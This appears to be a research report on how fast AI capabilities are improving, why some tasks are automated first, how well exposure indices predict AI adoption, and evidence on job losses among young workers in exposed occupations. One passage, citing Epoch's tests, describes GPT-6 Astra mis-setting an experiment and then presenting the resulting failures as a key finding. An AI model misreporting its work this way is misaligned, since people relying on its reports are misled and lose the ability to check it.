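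*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that AI time horizons, the length of tasks models can complete, double about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

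The same models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR had them design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a professional for three working days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares models with someone new to the job, such as a freelancer, who lacks an employee's background. METR chose most of its tasks from software, machine learning and cybersecurity and gave them clear success criteria. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score, and METR found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead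 of relying on automatic checks.

The exact length of a horizon is also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With an error of that size, the true value behind a 27-hour estimate could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

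Inside AI companies, horizons on everyday work are much shorter. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-style estimates are extrapolated from a different index of AI capability, which may account for some of the gap, but the messiness of real projects probably also contributes to a gap this large.

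Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to find the relevant context and use tools. Graders scored the results against the requirements a human employee would have to meet, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

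Hong and colleagues write that a human employee who submitted work of the same quality as GPT-6 Astra's would have to redo it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Anyone who relied on its report without checking the setup would have drawn a false conclusion.

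*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task in a second round in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a firm can't rely on a model to check its own work.

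Epoch removed basic chart-making from the test before it published the October results, because Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once AI can do them keeps the average score down, so the averages understate how much of the work AI has taken over. Epoch is also one small organisation whose staff write about AI, and a law firm or a bank might get different results.

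The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid freelance projects in fields including 3D design, architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work and count it as a success only if it is at least as good. When the index first appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, though newer models have come out since. These figures are far below Epoch's, partly because Epoch gives partial credit. A model that met 80% of the requirements on every project would score 80% on Epoch's scale but could score zero on the Remote Labor Index.

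Other tests built from professional work products choose their tasks by economic importance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise OpenAI's GDPval test for selecting fields by their share of GDP. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, including chip design, finance, law and cybersecurity. It leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

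This choice makes sense for comparing the best models, but it is less useful for finding out which tasks AI takes first, because Kan and colleagues note that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. Routine customer queries, for instance, may go to a cheap model long before chip design goes to an expensive one. In February 2026 Epoch AI reviewed benchmarks of this kind and concluded that progress on them will track economic usefulness, but that their tasks are too self-contained to show that work can be fully automated.

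### What the early tasks have in common

Four traits recur among the tasks that people already give to AI. The inputs are digital, someone can check the output quickly, a mistake costs little to put right, and the AI needs little connection to the firm's own systems. Each trait lowers a cost. Roughly, a firm gains from automating a task if

cost of a worker doing it > running cost + checking cost + (chance of an error × cost of the error) + (one-off integration cost ÷ number of repetitions)

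Large call centres can profitably automate work that a small firm with the same software cannot, because they spread the setup cost over more queries. In an invented example, a human agent costs $4 per customer query and AI costs $1.20: $0.50 to run, $0.30 for spot checks, and $0.40 for errors, since 2% of answers contain an error that costs $20. If connecting the AI to customer records costs $1 million, a firm with two million queries saves $2.30 on each, but a firm with 20,000 loses more than $47 on each. The break-even point is about 357,000 queries.

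Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best where a program can tell whether an answer is right, as in coding and mathematics. AI therefore improves fastest at tasks where people can also check its output most easily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' working hours at the company outnumbered employees' by six to one in August 2026. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half their working week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so each check takes less time.

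The table compares six tasks. The entries on traits are rough judgments, and the last column comes from Claude usage.

| Task | Digital inputs | Easy to check | Cheap errors | Little integration | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Yes | Often, with tests | Before release | No | 75% covered |
| Answering customers | Mostly | Partly | Usually | No | 70% covered |
| Data entry | Often scans | Yes | Varies | No | 67% covered, but a small share of traffic |
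| Market research | Yes | No | No | Yes | Over 60% covered |
| Payroll | Yes | Yes | No | No | Less than exposure predicts |
| Proofreading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Less than exposure predicts |

The last two rows draw on *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage* (Adhikari, 2026), which compared Claude usage with exposure scores in 586 occupations. Programmers and software developers accounted for over 13% of usage. Payroll clerks, data entry keyers, proofreaders and legal secretaries used Claude much less than their scores predicted. Adhikari attributes this mainly to rigid payroll and document systems, compliance rules and restrictions on tools.

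Payroll supports that explanation. The inputs are digital and the sums are easy to check, but the AI has to work inside a system that holds confidential data, and a mistake can leave someone unpaid. Authorising drug refills also lags. The request is short and digital, but an error can injure a patient.

Adhikari finds little use of AI for data entry and Anthropic finds 67% coverage because they measure different things. Adhikari used data that Anthropic released in March 2025 and looked at each occupation's share of all Claude usage, so an occupation with few workers gets a low figure even if those workers use AI heavily. Anthropic's figure is a year newer and depends on how much of the job's time goes to tasks seen in Claude traffic. A data entry keyer's main task is reading documents and typing in what they contain, so when that task counts as covered, most of the job counts as covered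 too.

Proofreading is harder to explain because it has all four traits and still lags. Perhaps writers now ask Claude to correct their drafts as they write, and Anthropic's software records the conversation as part of the writer's job. Spelling and grammar tools in word processors may also have taken over much of the work before people could bring it to Claude. In either case, proofreaders could lose work to AI while little AI use is recorded under their occupation.

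AI agents that operate a computer through its screen could help automate some of the clerical tasks that have lagged, since they can use the same software as a clerk. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the newer model can fill in online forms and update customer records. That would lower the cost of integrating AI with existing software, but a failure rate above a quarter is still too high for running payroll without someone checking the work.

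Customer service and programming lead even though neither fits the description completely. Answering a billing question requires the customer's account data, but a large call centre can spread the cost of connecting the AI to that data over millions of queries. Programmers work on a firm's most important systems, where a bug can be very expensive. But they catch many errors before customers see them by running tests and reviewing each other's changes, and they can restore an earlier version if an error gets through. These practices predate AI, and few other professions had anything as thorough.

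Low integration costs explain where firms start using AI better than they explain where firms gain most from it. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (not the Microsoft paper of the same title), Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. That requires far more investment than letting staff draft emails in a chat window, so tasks that depend on it are likely to come later.

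Market research is the hardest case to explain with the four traits. Nobody can quickly confirm that an analysis of next year's demand is right, and a bad one can lead a firm to launch the wrong product, yet analysts use Claude for most of their tasks. Some of that use is probably safe, since gathering sources or summarising survey answers leaves the conclusions to the analyst. But Epoch's models performed worst at choosing the key findings, and a reader of a fluent report may not notice a bad choice. AI can take on a task early because its errors do little harm, but also because they take a long time to discover.

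## Do exposure scores predict where AI is adopted?

Exposure scores predict fairly well which occupations use AI more than others, but they predict poorly how many people in an occupation use it. Researchers test the scores against surveys of workers or firms about their AI use, or against an AI company's usage data. They usually report the correlation between score and use across occupations. The square of that correlation is the share of the variation in use that the score explains, so a correlation of 0.7 means the score explains about half.

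### Surveys of workers and firms

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed survey, covered about 14,000 US workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Respondents gave their occupation and saw its ten most important activities in O\*NET. They then ticked the ones they do and the ones generative AI regularly helps them with. By the last round, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

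The table compares six scores with the share of workers in each occupation who use AI. One is a 2018 index by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that rates how suitable work is for machine learning in general.

| Index | Correlation with AI use | Share of differences explained |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues, 2021 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, δ = 1 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, δ = 0.5 | 0.63 | 40% |
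| Webb, 2020 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, δ = 0 | 0.21 | 5% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2018 | 0.08 | 1% |

The best predictor of AI adoption is an index that predates ChatGPT and is based on abilities rather than tasks. The second best is the most generous version of the 2023 test, which gives full credit for speed-ups that need additional software. The strictest version, which counts only what a chatbot can do without that software, has almost no predictive value. One likely reason is that companies have since built much of the software that raters in 2023 thought was missing.

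*Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) finds a much weaker link in Germany, where exposure alone explained 14% of the differences in AI use between occupations. The study used DiWaBe, a representative survey of German employees linked to records on the workers and their workplaces. The survey answers date from 2024, so exposure scores may have become better predictors as AI spread. Differences between the two questionnaires may also contribute to the weaker link.

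Predicting which firms adopt AI is harder still. In *Who Adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) scored 2,799 Danish firms by the mix of occupations they employed in 2015, then checked which reported using AI in 2023 or 2024. They compared firms in the same sector and region and adjusted for size, age and other traits. The strongest predictor was an index by Erik Engberg and colleagues that tracks AI's progress on benchmarks year by year. Firms one standard deviation higher on it were 8.9 percentage points more likely to have adopted AI. The difference was 6.9 points for Felten and colleagues' index, with weak statistical support. The indices by Webb and by Eloundou and colleagues had no detectable link to adoption.

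This is a harsh test of Eloundou and colleagues' index, because the index rates exposure to generative AI, which Pulito and colleagues left out. They counted machine learning, language processing, image recognition and voice recognition as AI. But the Danish result is still a reason not to use a single index to represent AI in general, as economists often do.

### Why firms keep workers on tasks that AI can do

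An exposure score compares AI with a worker on speed. A firm compares them on cost. Lindenlaub and colleagues therefore base their own index on comparative advantage, meaning how much AI delivers for its cost relative to what a particular worker delivers for their pay. In simplified form, AI is the better choice if

AI's output per hour ÷ AI's user cost per hour > worker's output per hour ÷ hourly wage

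The user cost is the cost of having AI do the task, which plausibly includes integration and checking as well as the price of the software.

In an invented example, a clerk checks 12 invoices an hour for €24, and an AI system checks 60 an hour at a user cost of €150.

| Case | Clerk's invoices per euro | AI's invoices per euro | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.50 | 0.40 | Clerk |
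| The clerk earns €36 | 0.33 | 0.40 | AI |
| The clerk earns €36 and checks 18 an hour | 0.50 | 0.40 | Clerk |
| AI's user cost falls to €100 | 0.50 | 0.60 | AI |

AI is more than three times as fast as the clerk in every row, so an exposure index would give the task the same score each time. The clerk in the first row keeps the task because they earn less than someone who works just as fast. The third clerk keeps the task despite being expensive.

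To turn this into an index, Lindenlaub and colleagues first estimate how productive workers are relative to their pay. They then convert existing exposure scores into estimates of AI's productivity at each task. Nobody publishes the user cost of AI for each task, so they infer it from which workers use AI. Suppose clerks who check 0.50 invoices per euro of pay work by hand, while clerks who check 0.33 use AI. AI must then check between 0.33 and 0.50 invoices per euro. If it checks 60 invoices an hour, its user cost must be between €120 and €180 an hour. The actual estimation is statistical but follows the same logic.

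The finished index explains almost 60% of the differences in AI use between German occupations. For about 30% of workers, its result differs substantially from that of exposure alone.

The index already contains information about who uses AI, so the 60% doesn't measure how well it forecasts adoption. If workers avoid AI for some task because a regulator forbids it, the method records a high user cost, and the index then correctly shows little use. Nobody could have calculated that cost before people had the chance to adopt AI. A test of the index as a forecast would use occupations or later years whose adoption data didn't inform the cost estimates. The 14% for exposure alone doesn't draw on adoption data, so the gap between the two figures probably overstates how much better the new index would predict adoption.

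The account is still useful because it explains why adoption can stay flat for a long time and then jump. In the example, cutting the user cost from €150 to €121 changes nothing, but cutting it by another €2 makes AI the better choice for every clerk with the same pay and pace.

### Office work below its score, computing above

Bick and colleagues also calculated how many workers in each occupation would use AI if use followed the 2023 scores at a δ of 1. The occupations where actual use falls furthest below this prediction are mostly clerical, and several of those where it is furthest above are in computing.

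| Occupation | Predicted share using AI | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Insurance claims clerks | 61% | 34% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Network and systems administrators | 57% | 82% |
| Information security analysts | 57% | 85% |

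Three of these occupations have the same prediction, 61%, which appears to be the top of the scale. Once nearly all of a job's tasks count as exposed, the score can't rise further, so it can't distinguish medical secretaries from other occupations with the top score.

Adhikari found the same pattern in Claude usage. Usage in computing occupations was on average more than two standard deviations above the level their exposure scores predicted, while usage in office occupations was about half a standard deviation below. Computer programmers were more than 11 standard deviations above their predicted level, nearly three times as far as the next occupation.

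Bick and colleagues suggest two reasons why clerical workers use AI less than predicted. Clerks may have fewer of the computer skills that make AI easy to pick up, and less to gain from working faster. Their tasks also often involve confidential records, fixed procedures and compliance rules. Results for single tasks fit this second reason. Only 8% of people who check documents for accuracy or compliance use AI for it, against a predicted 28%, while half of those who research laws and precedents do. Both tasks involve reading legal text, but people who check documents are responsible for catching errors. People in jobs that use AI more than predicted tend to have more freedom to decide how they work, so they can try a new tool without asking permission.

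Part of the shortfall may come from the survey method. Anthropic puts coverage of a customer service representative's work at 70%, yet only 30% of representatives in the survey use generative AI. Both figures can be right, because Anthropic's includes API requests, which a firm's software can make to answer customers without any employee using AI. A survey of an occupation's workers also misses people whose jobs have already gone to a chatbot. Low use among clerks can therefore mean either that firms haven't adopted AI for this work or that they use it without the clerks' involvement. Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound, because people may also fail to notice AI inside familiar software.

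Some of the results where adoption exceeded the prediction may be unreliable. In the survey, 61% of construction equipment operators said they use generative AI at work, against a predicted 20%, and so did 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers. An occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included, and the standard error for a group that small is about 11 percentage points. Picking the most extreme results out of hundreds of occupations also makes it more likely that they are due to chance. The respondents came from an online panel, and laundry workers who fill in online surveys may use more software than their colleagues.

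Usage data and survey data give different results for managers. UDLAP's *From predictions to practice*, a Mexican university's summary of a World Bank analysis of Claude usage, reports that managers use AI less than their exposure suggests. In the American survey, chief executives use it far more than predicted. The most likely explanation is that an AI company's software infers a user's occupation from the conversation. When a manager asks Claude to tidy up a spreadsheet, the software may assign the conversation to another occupation.

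Within any occupation, workers differ a great deal in whether they use AI. Occupation explains about 18% of the variation in whether a person uses AI, and the best exposure scores capture roughly half of that. The task explains even less, at 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Also accounting for differences between individual workers raises that figure to 44%, but age, sex, race and education explain almost none of the increase.

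Bick and colleagues think experience with AI leads workers to use it for more tasks. Among current users, those who were already using AI six months earlier apply it to 0.4 more tasks than newer users in comparable jobs, or about 9% of the 4.7 tasks that workers perform on average. Early users may be more enthusiastic about AI, so the researchers also compared people in similar occupations whose other tasks were more or less suited to it. By that estimate, a worker who used AI for all of their other tasks would be about 55 percentage points more likely to use it for a given task than one who used it for none. If people learn from experience in this way, AI use will keep spreading within occupations even if their exposure scores don't change.

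### Claude usage and the circularity problem

Mouchel and colleagues compared their indices with Anthropic's observed exposure across 756 occupations. The 2023 benchmark has a correlation of 0.64 with observed exposure, and their best version, the calibrated index with context, reaches 0.69. The improvement is small but statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.08. When occupations are compared only by rank, both indices have a correlation of 0.70, so the improvement comes entirely from how far apart the scores are.

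Calibration fits the index to Claude usage, which could by itself improve the match. To rule this out, Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the weights for each occupation without using any of its tasks, and the correlation stayed at 0.69. Context helped more than calibration, raising the correlation from 0.60 to 0.66 in versions never fitted to Anthropic's data.

The comparison with the 2023 benchmark is partly circular, because Anthropic sets a task's observed exposure to zero whenever the benchmark rates the task E0, however often people use Claude for it. The comparison therefore cannot reveal cases where people use AI for tasks that the benchmark rated as out of its reach.

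Two hypothetical occupations each have ten equally long tasks. The benchmark rates eight of the first occupation's tasks as feasible for AI and two of the second's, and rates the rest E0. Workers in both occupations use Claude for half of the feasible tasks and half of the E0 tasks. Observed exposure counts only the feasible tasks for which they use Claude, which is four in the first occupation and one in the second. The benchmark therefore seems to have predicted a fourfold difference in adoption, although workers in both occupations use Claude for the same number of tasks.

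Mouchel and colleagues' results for single tasks show how much the benchmark's accuracy depends on this rule. They set aside 3,391 tasks, 257 of which had observed exposure above zero. Given one random task with recorded use and one without, the benchmark ranks the used one higher about 77% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. But every task with recorded use is, by construction, among the 1,863 that the benchmark rated feasible. Within that group, the benchmark ranks the used task higher 54% of the time, little better than chance, while the new indices do so 64 to 67% of the time.

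Mouchel and colleagues' scores have an advantage partly because they use a finer scale, while the benchmark has only two values for feasible tasks, 0.5 and 1. When the researchers rounded their scores to the same steps, the success rate was still 60 to 64%.

The distortion is probably smaller in practice than in the invented example, because E0 tasks account for only about 3% of Claude usage. But that figure measures volume, so the rule could still remove many tasks that people occasionally use Claude for.

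Adhikari's comparison avoids this circularity by using each occupation's share of Claude usage without the feasibility rule. That share has a correlation of only 0.36 with GPT-4's 2023 ratings, and none of the seven measures tested explains more than 13% of the differences between occupations. Removing the circularity only partly explains the drop, because large occupations also get larger shares and the very high figure for programmers lowers every correlation. Rank correlations, which are less affected by such outliers, range from 0.49 to 0.64.

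Usage data have a further weakness, which also affects Adhikari's comparison. Bick and colleagues report that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fall under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that activity. Most people who edit text are lawyers, researchers or managers who do it as part of other work. The survey's data on which tasks people use AI for correlate below 0.4 with the logs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the three companies' logs agree no better with one another. Yin and Ogut (2026) add that scores from such logs partly reflect which occupations use the platform.

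### Low-wage countries

Most exposure indices describe American jobs, but workers in highly exposed jobs also use AI more in Europe. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) draws on face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, most of them conducted in the first half of 2024. Overall, 12% used generative AI at work. The share was 1.5% in the least exposed fifth of jobs and nearly a quarter in the most exposed fifth.

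The link between exposure scores and AI use varies widely by country. In Romania and Portugal it was close to zero, because even people in highly exposed occupations rarely used AI. In countries with more AI use overall, most of the additional use came from exposed workers. The best predictor of a strong link was the share of workers who use a computer almost all the time, with a correlation of 0.88. After Henseke accounted for computer use, workplace training still helped predict the strength of the link, but output per worker did not.

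Income may still matter. Richer countries have more computers in their offices, so adjusting for computer use may remove much of the effect of income. Output per worker is also the wrong measure for testing the comparative-advantage account, which depends on what workers produce relative to their pay. Where both are low, as in many poorer economies, AI is no less attractive than elsewhere. Low pay best protects a task from automation where the worker is as productive as one in a rich country, as when an agent in Manila answers an American company's customers.

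The gap is wider in Claude usage data because they cover countries much poorer than any in Europe's survey. The World Bank analysis that UDLAP summarises uses an index of usage per person, with the global benchmark set at 1. High-income countries average 2.02, middle-income countries are far below 1, and low-income countries are close to 0. In middle-income countries, IT workers account for nearly half of all use, and IT workers and teachers together account for almost three-quarters. AI therefore seems to reach programmers first in poorer countries too, which matters for India because its IT services firms sell programmers' work.

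Price is an obstacle to adoption. Imas, in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, cites an estimate that people in low-income countries would have to spend more than three years' income on a ChatGPT Pro subscription. Cheaper plans exist, and employers can pay per request. But AI companies charge much the same in dollars everywhere, so the cost stays high even where the wages AI would replace are low.

### Ranking and level

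With a rank correlation of 0.70 between exposure scores and actual use, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen occupations will also have higher use about three times out of four, if both measures are roughly bell-shaped. That is accurate enough for a government deciding which occupations to study first. But the errors are systematic, and relying on the scores alone would overestimate AI use among clerks and underestimate it among system administrators.

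No such rule of thumb exists for converting exposure scores into levels of adoption. The average task scores about 0.35 on the 2023 benchmark but only 0.07 on observed exposure, a fivefold gap. Mouchel and colleagues fitted their index to Claude usage but still could not close the gap, because all seven models rated tasks far above the observed level. The predicted shares in the American survey are closer to actual adoption only because Bick and colleagues used the survey's own results to calculate them.

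Adoption has also risen while Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 exposure ratings have stayed the same. The share of American workers who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a short summary of the same survey.

Last year's adoption predicts near-term adoption better than any exposure index. Across American occupations, the shares of workers using AI in November 2025 and in May 2026 have a correlation of 0.80, even though each survey round covered only a few thousand workers. The best exposure score has a correlation of 0.73 with adoption in all four rounds combined. Exposure scores are most useful where no survey exists yet, including in most of the countries that sell outsourced office work.

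## Have exposed occupations lost jobs so far?

As a group, American occupations with high exposure scores have not lost a measurable number of jobs, but they employ markedly fewer young people than they would if they had kept pace with other occupations. The main dispute is how much of that shortfall AI caused.

Most of the evidence comes from difference-in-differences studies, which sort occupations by exposure score and compare how employment changed in the more and less exposed ones after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This comparison removes the effect of a downturn that hits every occupation equally. But if a shock other than AI hits exposed occupations harder, such as a slump at technology companies, the estimated effect of AI will wrongly include it. Any error in the exposure scores also carries over into the estimate of lost jobs, because the scores determine which occupations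 count as exposed.

### Young workers

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), follows millions of American workers using records from the payroll processor ADP. In August 2026 the researchers extended the data to June 2026. They found no economy-wide displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

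The summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), reports that employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. The 19% is the decline in the first group relative to the second (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), not the share of exposed jobs that disappeared. Almost half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

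Most of the adjustment came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs, and base pay hardly changed. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and held steady or rose where AI mostly helps workers. Young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that depend on knowledge picked up through practice. This pattern is consistent with AI being trained on written text.

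Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and give several reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education. Some of it opened before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. After they improved their data processing, the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to the choice of method.

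A second study, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026), uses public data and an exposure index that changes with the technology. It scores occupations at four stages: machine learning before ChatGPT, chatbots, reasoning models and AI agents. A language model split O\*NET's tasks into 99,157 subtasks. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then rated how much time AI could save on each subtask, whether AI could finish it alone, and whether people would keep an advantage at it. The average occupation's score rose from about 12 out of 100 at the first stage to 45 at the last.

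Dominski and colleagues then used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of about 60,000 households used to calculate the official American unemployment rate. They tested whether employment changed differently between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026 in occupations whose scores had risen more, adjusting for the age, sex, race, education and region of each occupation's workers. The table gives the change associated with an extra 12 points of exposure (one standard deviation), roughly the gap between the average office occupation and the average computer occupation. A log point is close to one per cent.

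| Group | Change in number of workers, log points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | −1.89 | 1.45 |
| Under 30 | −8.20 | 1.92 |
| Under 30, no bachelor's degree | −9.80 | 2.58 |
| Under 30, bachelor's degree | −2.87 | 3.46 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 0.66 | 1.60 |
| Aged 30 to 49, bachelor's degree | 4.49 | 2.13 |
| Aged 50 to 64 | −0.83 | 1.88 |

For all workers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4.7 to +1.0, so the data are compatible with a modest fall or no fall. The fall among workers under 30 is clear. The most and least exposed quarters of occupations differ by about 2.6 standard deviations, which implies a gap of about 19%. That matches the payroll figure, although the two studies use different age groups and divide occupations differently.

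The two studies agree less on which workers were affected. Dominski and colleagues find the clearest fall among young people without a degree, although public concern has centred on graduates looking for their first job in technology. Office and administrative occupations employ only 13% of young workers but account for 42% of the estimated fall among under-30s. Customer service representatives alone account for roughly a quarter of the total. Computer and mathematical occupations contribute 2%, even though their exposure rose the most. However, the estimate for young graduates is too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as the one among non-graduates.

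Part of the estimate also reflects growth in jobs with little exposure to AI. Registered nurses, for example, push the estimate down because their exposure rose little while their employment held up. Occupations with below-average increases in exposure account for about two fifths of the under-30 result.

The 8% figure depends on very recent data. The estimate was −3.18 (standard error 2.66) for the three years ending in the last quarter of 2025, and −8.16 for the three years ending one quarter later. Dominski and colleagues date the spread of AI agents at work to January 2026, so agents may have sped up the decline, but two quarters of data are too few to establish that. Their alternative method, which uses every quarter since early 2023, gives a decline of about 5%.

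### Workers of all ages

Studies of all workers mostly find little evidence of job losses. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic compared unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30% with none. The gap between the groups barely changed after ChatGPT's release. They estimate that their method would detect a difference of about one percentage point. Unemployment in the exposed group is about 3%, so the method would easily detect a doubling like the one in the 2007–2009 recession, but it could miss a rise to 3.75%.

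Hiring of young workers into the most exposed occupations appears to have slowed. Each month, about 2% of 22- to 25-year-olds start a new job in a less exposed occupation, and that share has stayed stable. The share starting one in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, that share is 14% below its 2022 level, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 show no such fall.

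Data on job postings and layoffs give similar results. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) used job postings from the data firm Lightcast up to February 2025 and monthly moves out of work from the Current Population Survey up to late 2025. They used the scores of Eloundou and colleagues to predict AI adoption, because actual adoption may rise in occupations where firms are already cutting costs. An extra ten percentage points of predicted adoption was associated with 2.7% fewer postings and a rise of 0.14 percentage points in the monthly rate at which workers become unemployed, but neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

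Hartley and colleagues conclude that the data rule out anything close to mass displacement, in contrast to their survey, in which the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years. Smaller losses remain possible. The confidence intervals include a fall in postings of up to about 8% for every ten points of adoption, and a rise of up to 0.37 points in the monthly rate of job loss, a third of its normal level of about 1.1%. Predicted adoption is about 20 points higher in an occupation with an exposure score of 0.8 than in one with a score of 0.2, so the data are still compatible with postings falling about 15% in the more exposed occupation relative to the other.

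Unemployment claims record layoffs more directly. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, matched claimants' previous occupations with exposure scores and tracked claims through May 2026. Claims from the most, middle and least exposed groups moved roughly in parallel. The most exposed group made up 27.8% of claims in 2017 to 2019 and 30.3% in 2023 to 2025, and the researchers found no statistically significant increase from before the pandemic. The result was the same with Eloundou and colleagues' scores and with measures based on Claude usage.

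To check whether the data could reveal AI-related layoffs, the researchers looked at six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs. TechInformed reports that about 58% of affected employees filed claims within ten weeks. The tracker can therefore detect layoffs in exposed jobs, but an employer's announcement doesn't prove that AI caused them. *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the suspicion that companies are "AI-washing", or using AI to justify layoffs they would have made anyway.

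Within the statewide total, Hyman and colleagues found that claims from exposed workers rose among college graduates, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology-related sectors, and stayed high through May 2026. Dominski and colleagues found that unemployment among graduates in the more exposed occupations rose by 0.55 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which may explain much of the increase in California. Hyman and colleagues find the part that continued into 2025 and 2026 harder to explain without AI.

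The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the mix of occupations in the economy. Its researchers explained at Brookings that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people working in the jobs at greatest risk should shrink. They found that the labour market was broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the lab again found that AI had not caused major unemployment and that its effects resembled those of the internet's early years. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* adds that people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed for longer. A measure of the whole economy is bound to miss changes within a single age group, since firms can replace young clerks with older ones without changing the number of clerks.

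Results from Europe are mixed. Dominski and colleagues cite several studies of Nordic administrative records that found little effect on young workers. Hyman and colleagues cite a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in which firms that adopted AI did not change their employment significantly. But SIEPR reports that researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in both the UK and the US, beginning in 2022.

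### How both sets of findings can be right

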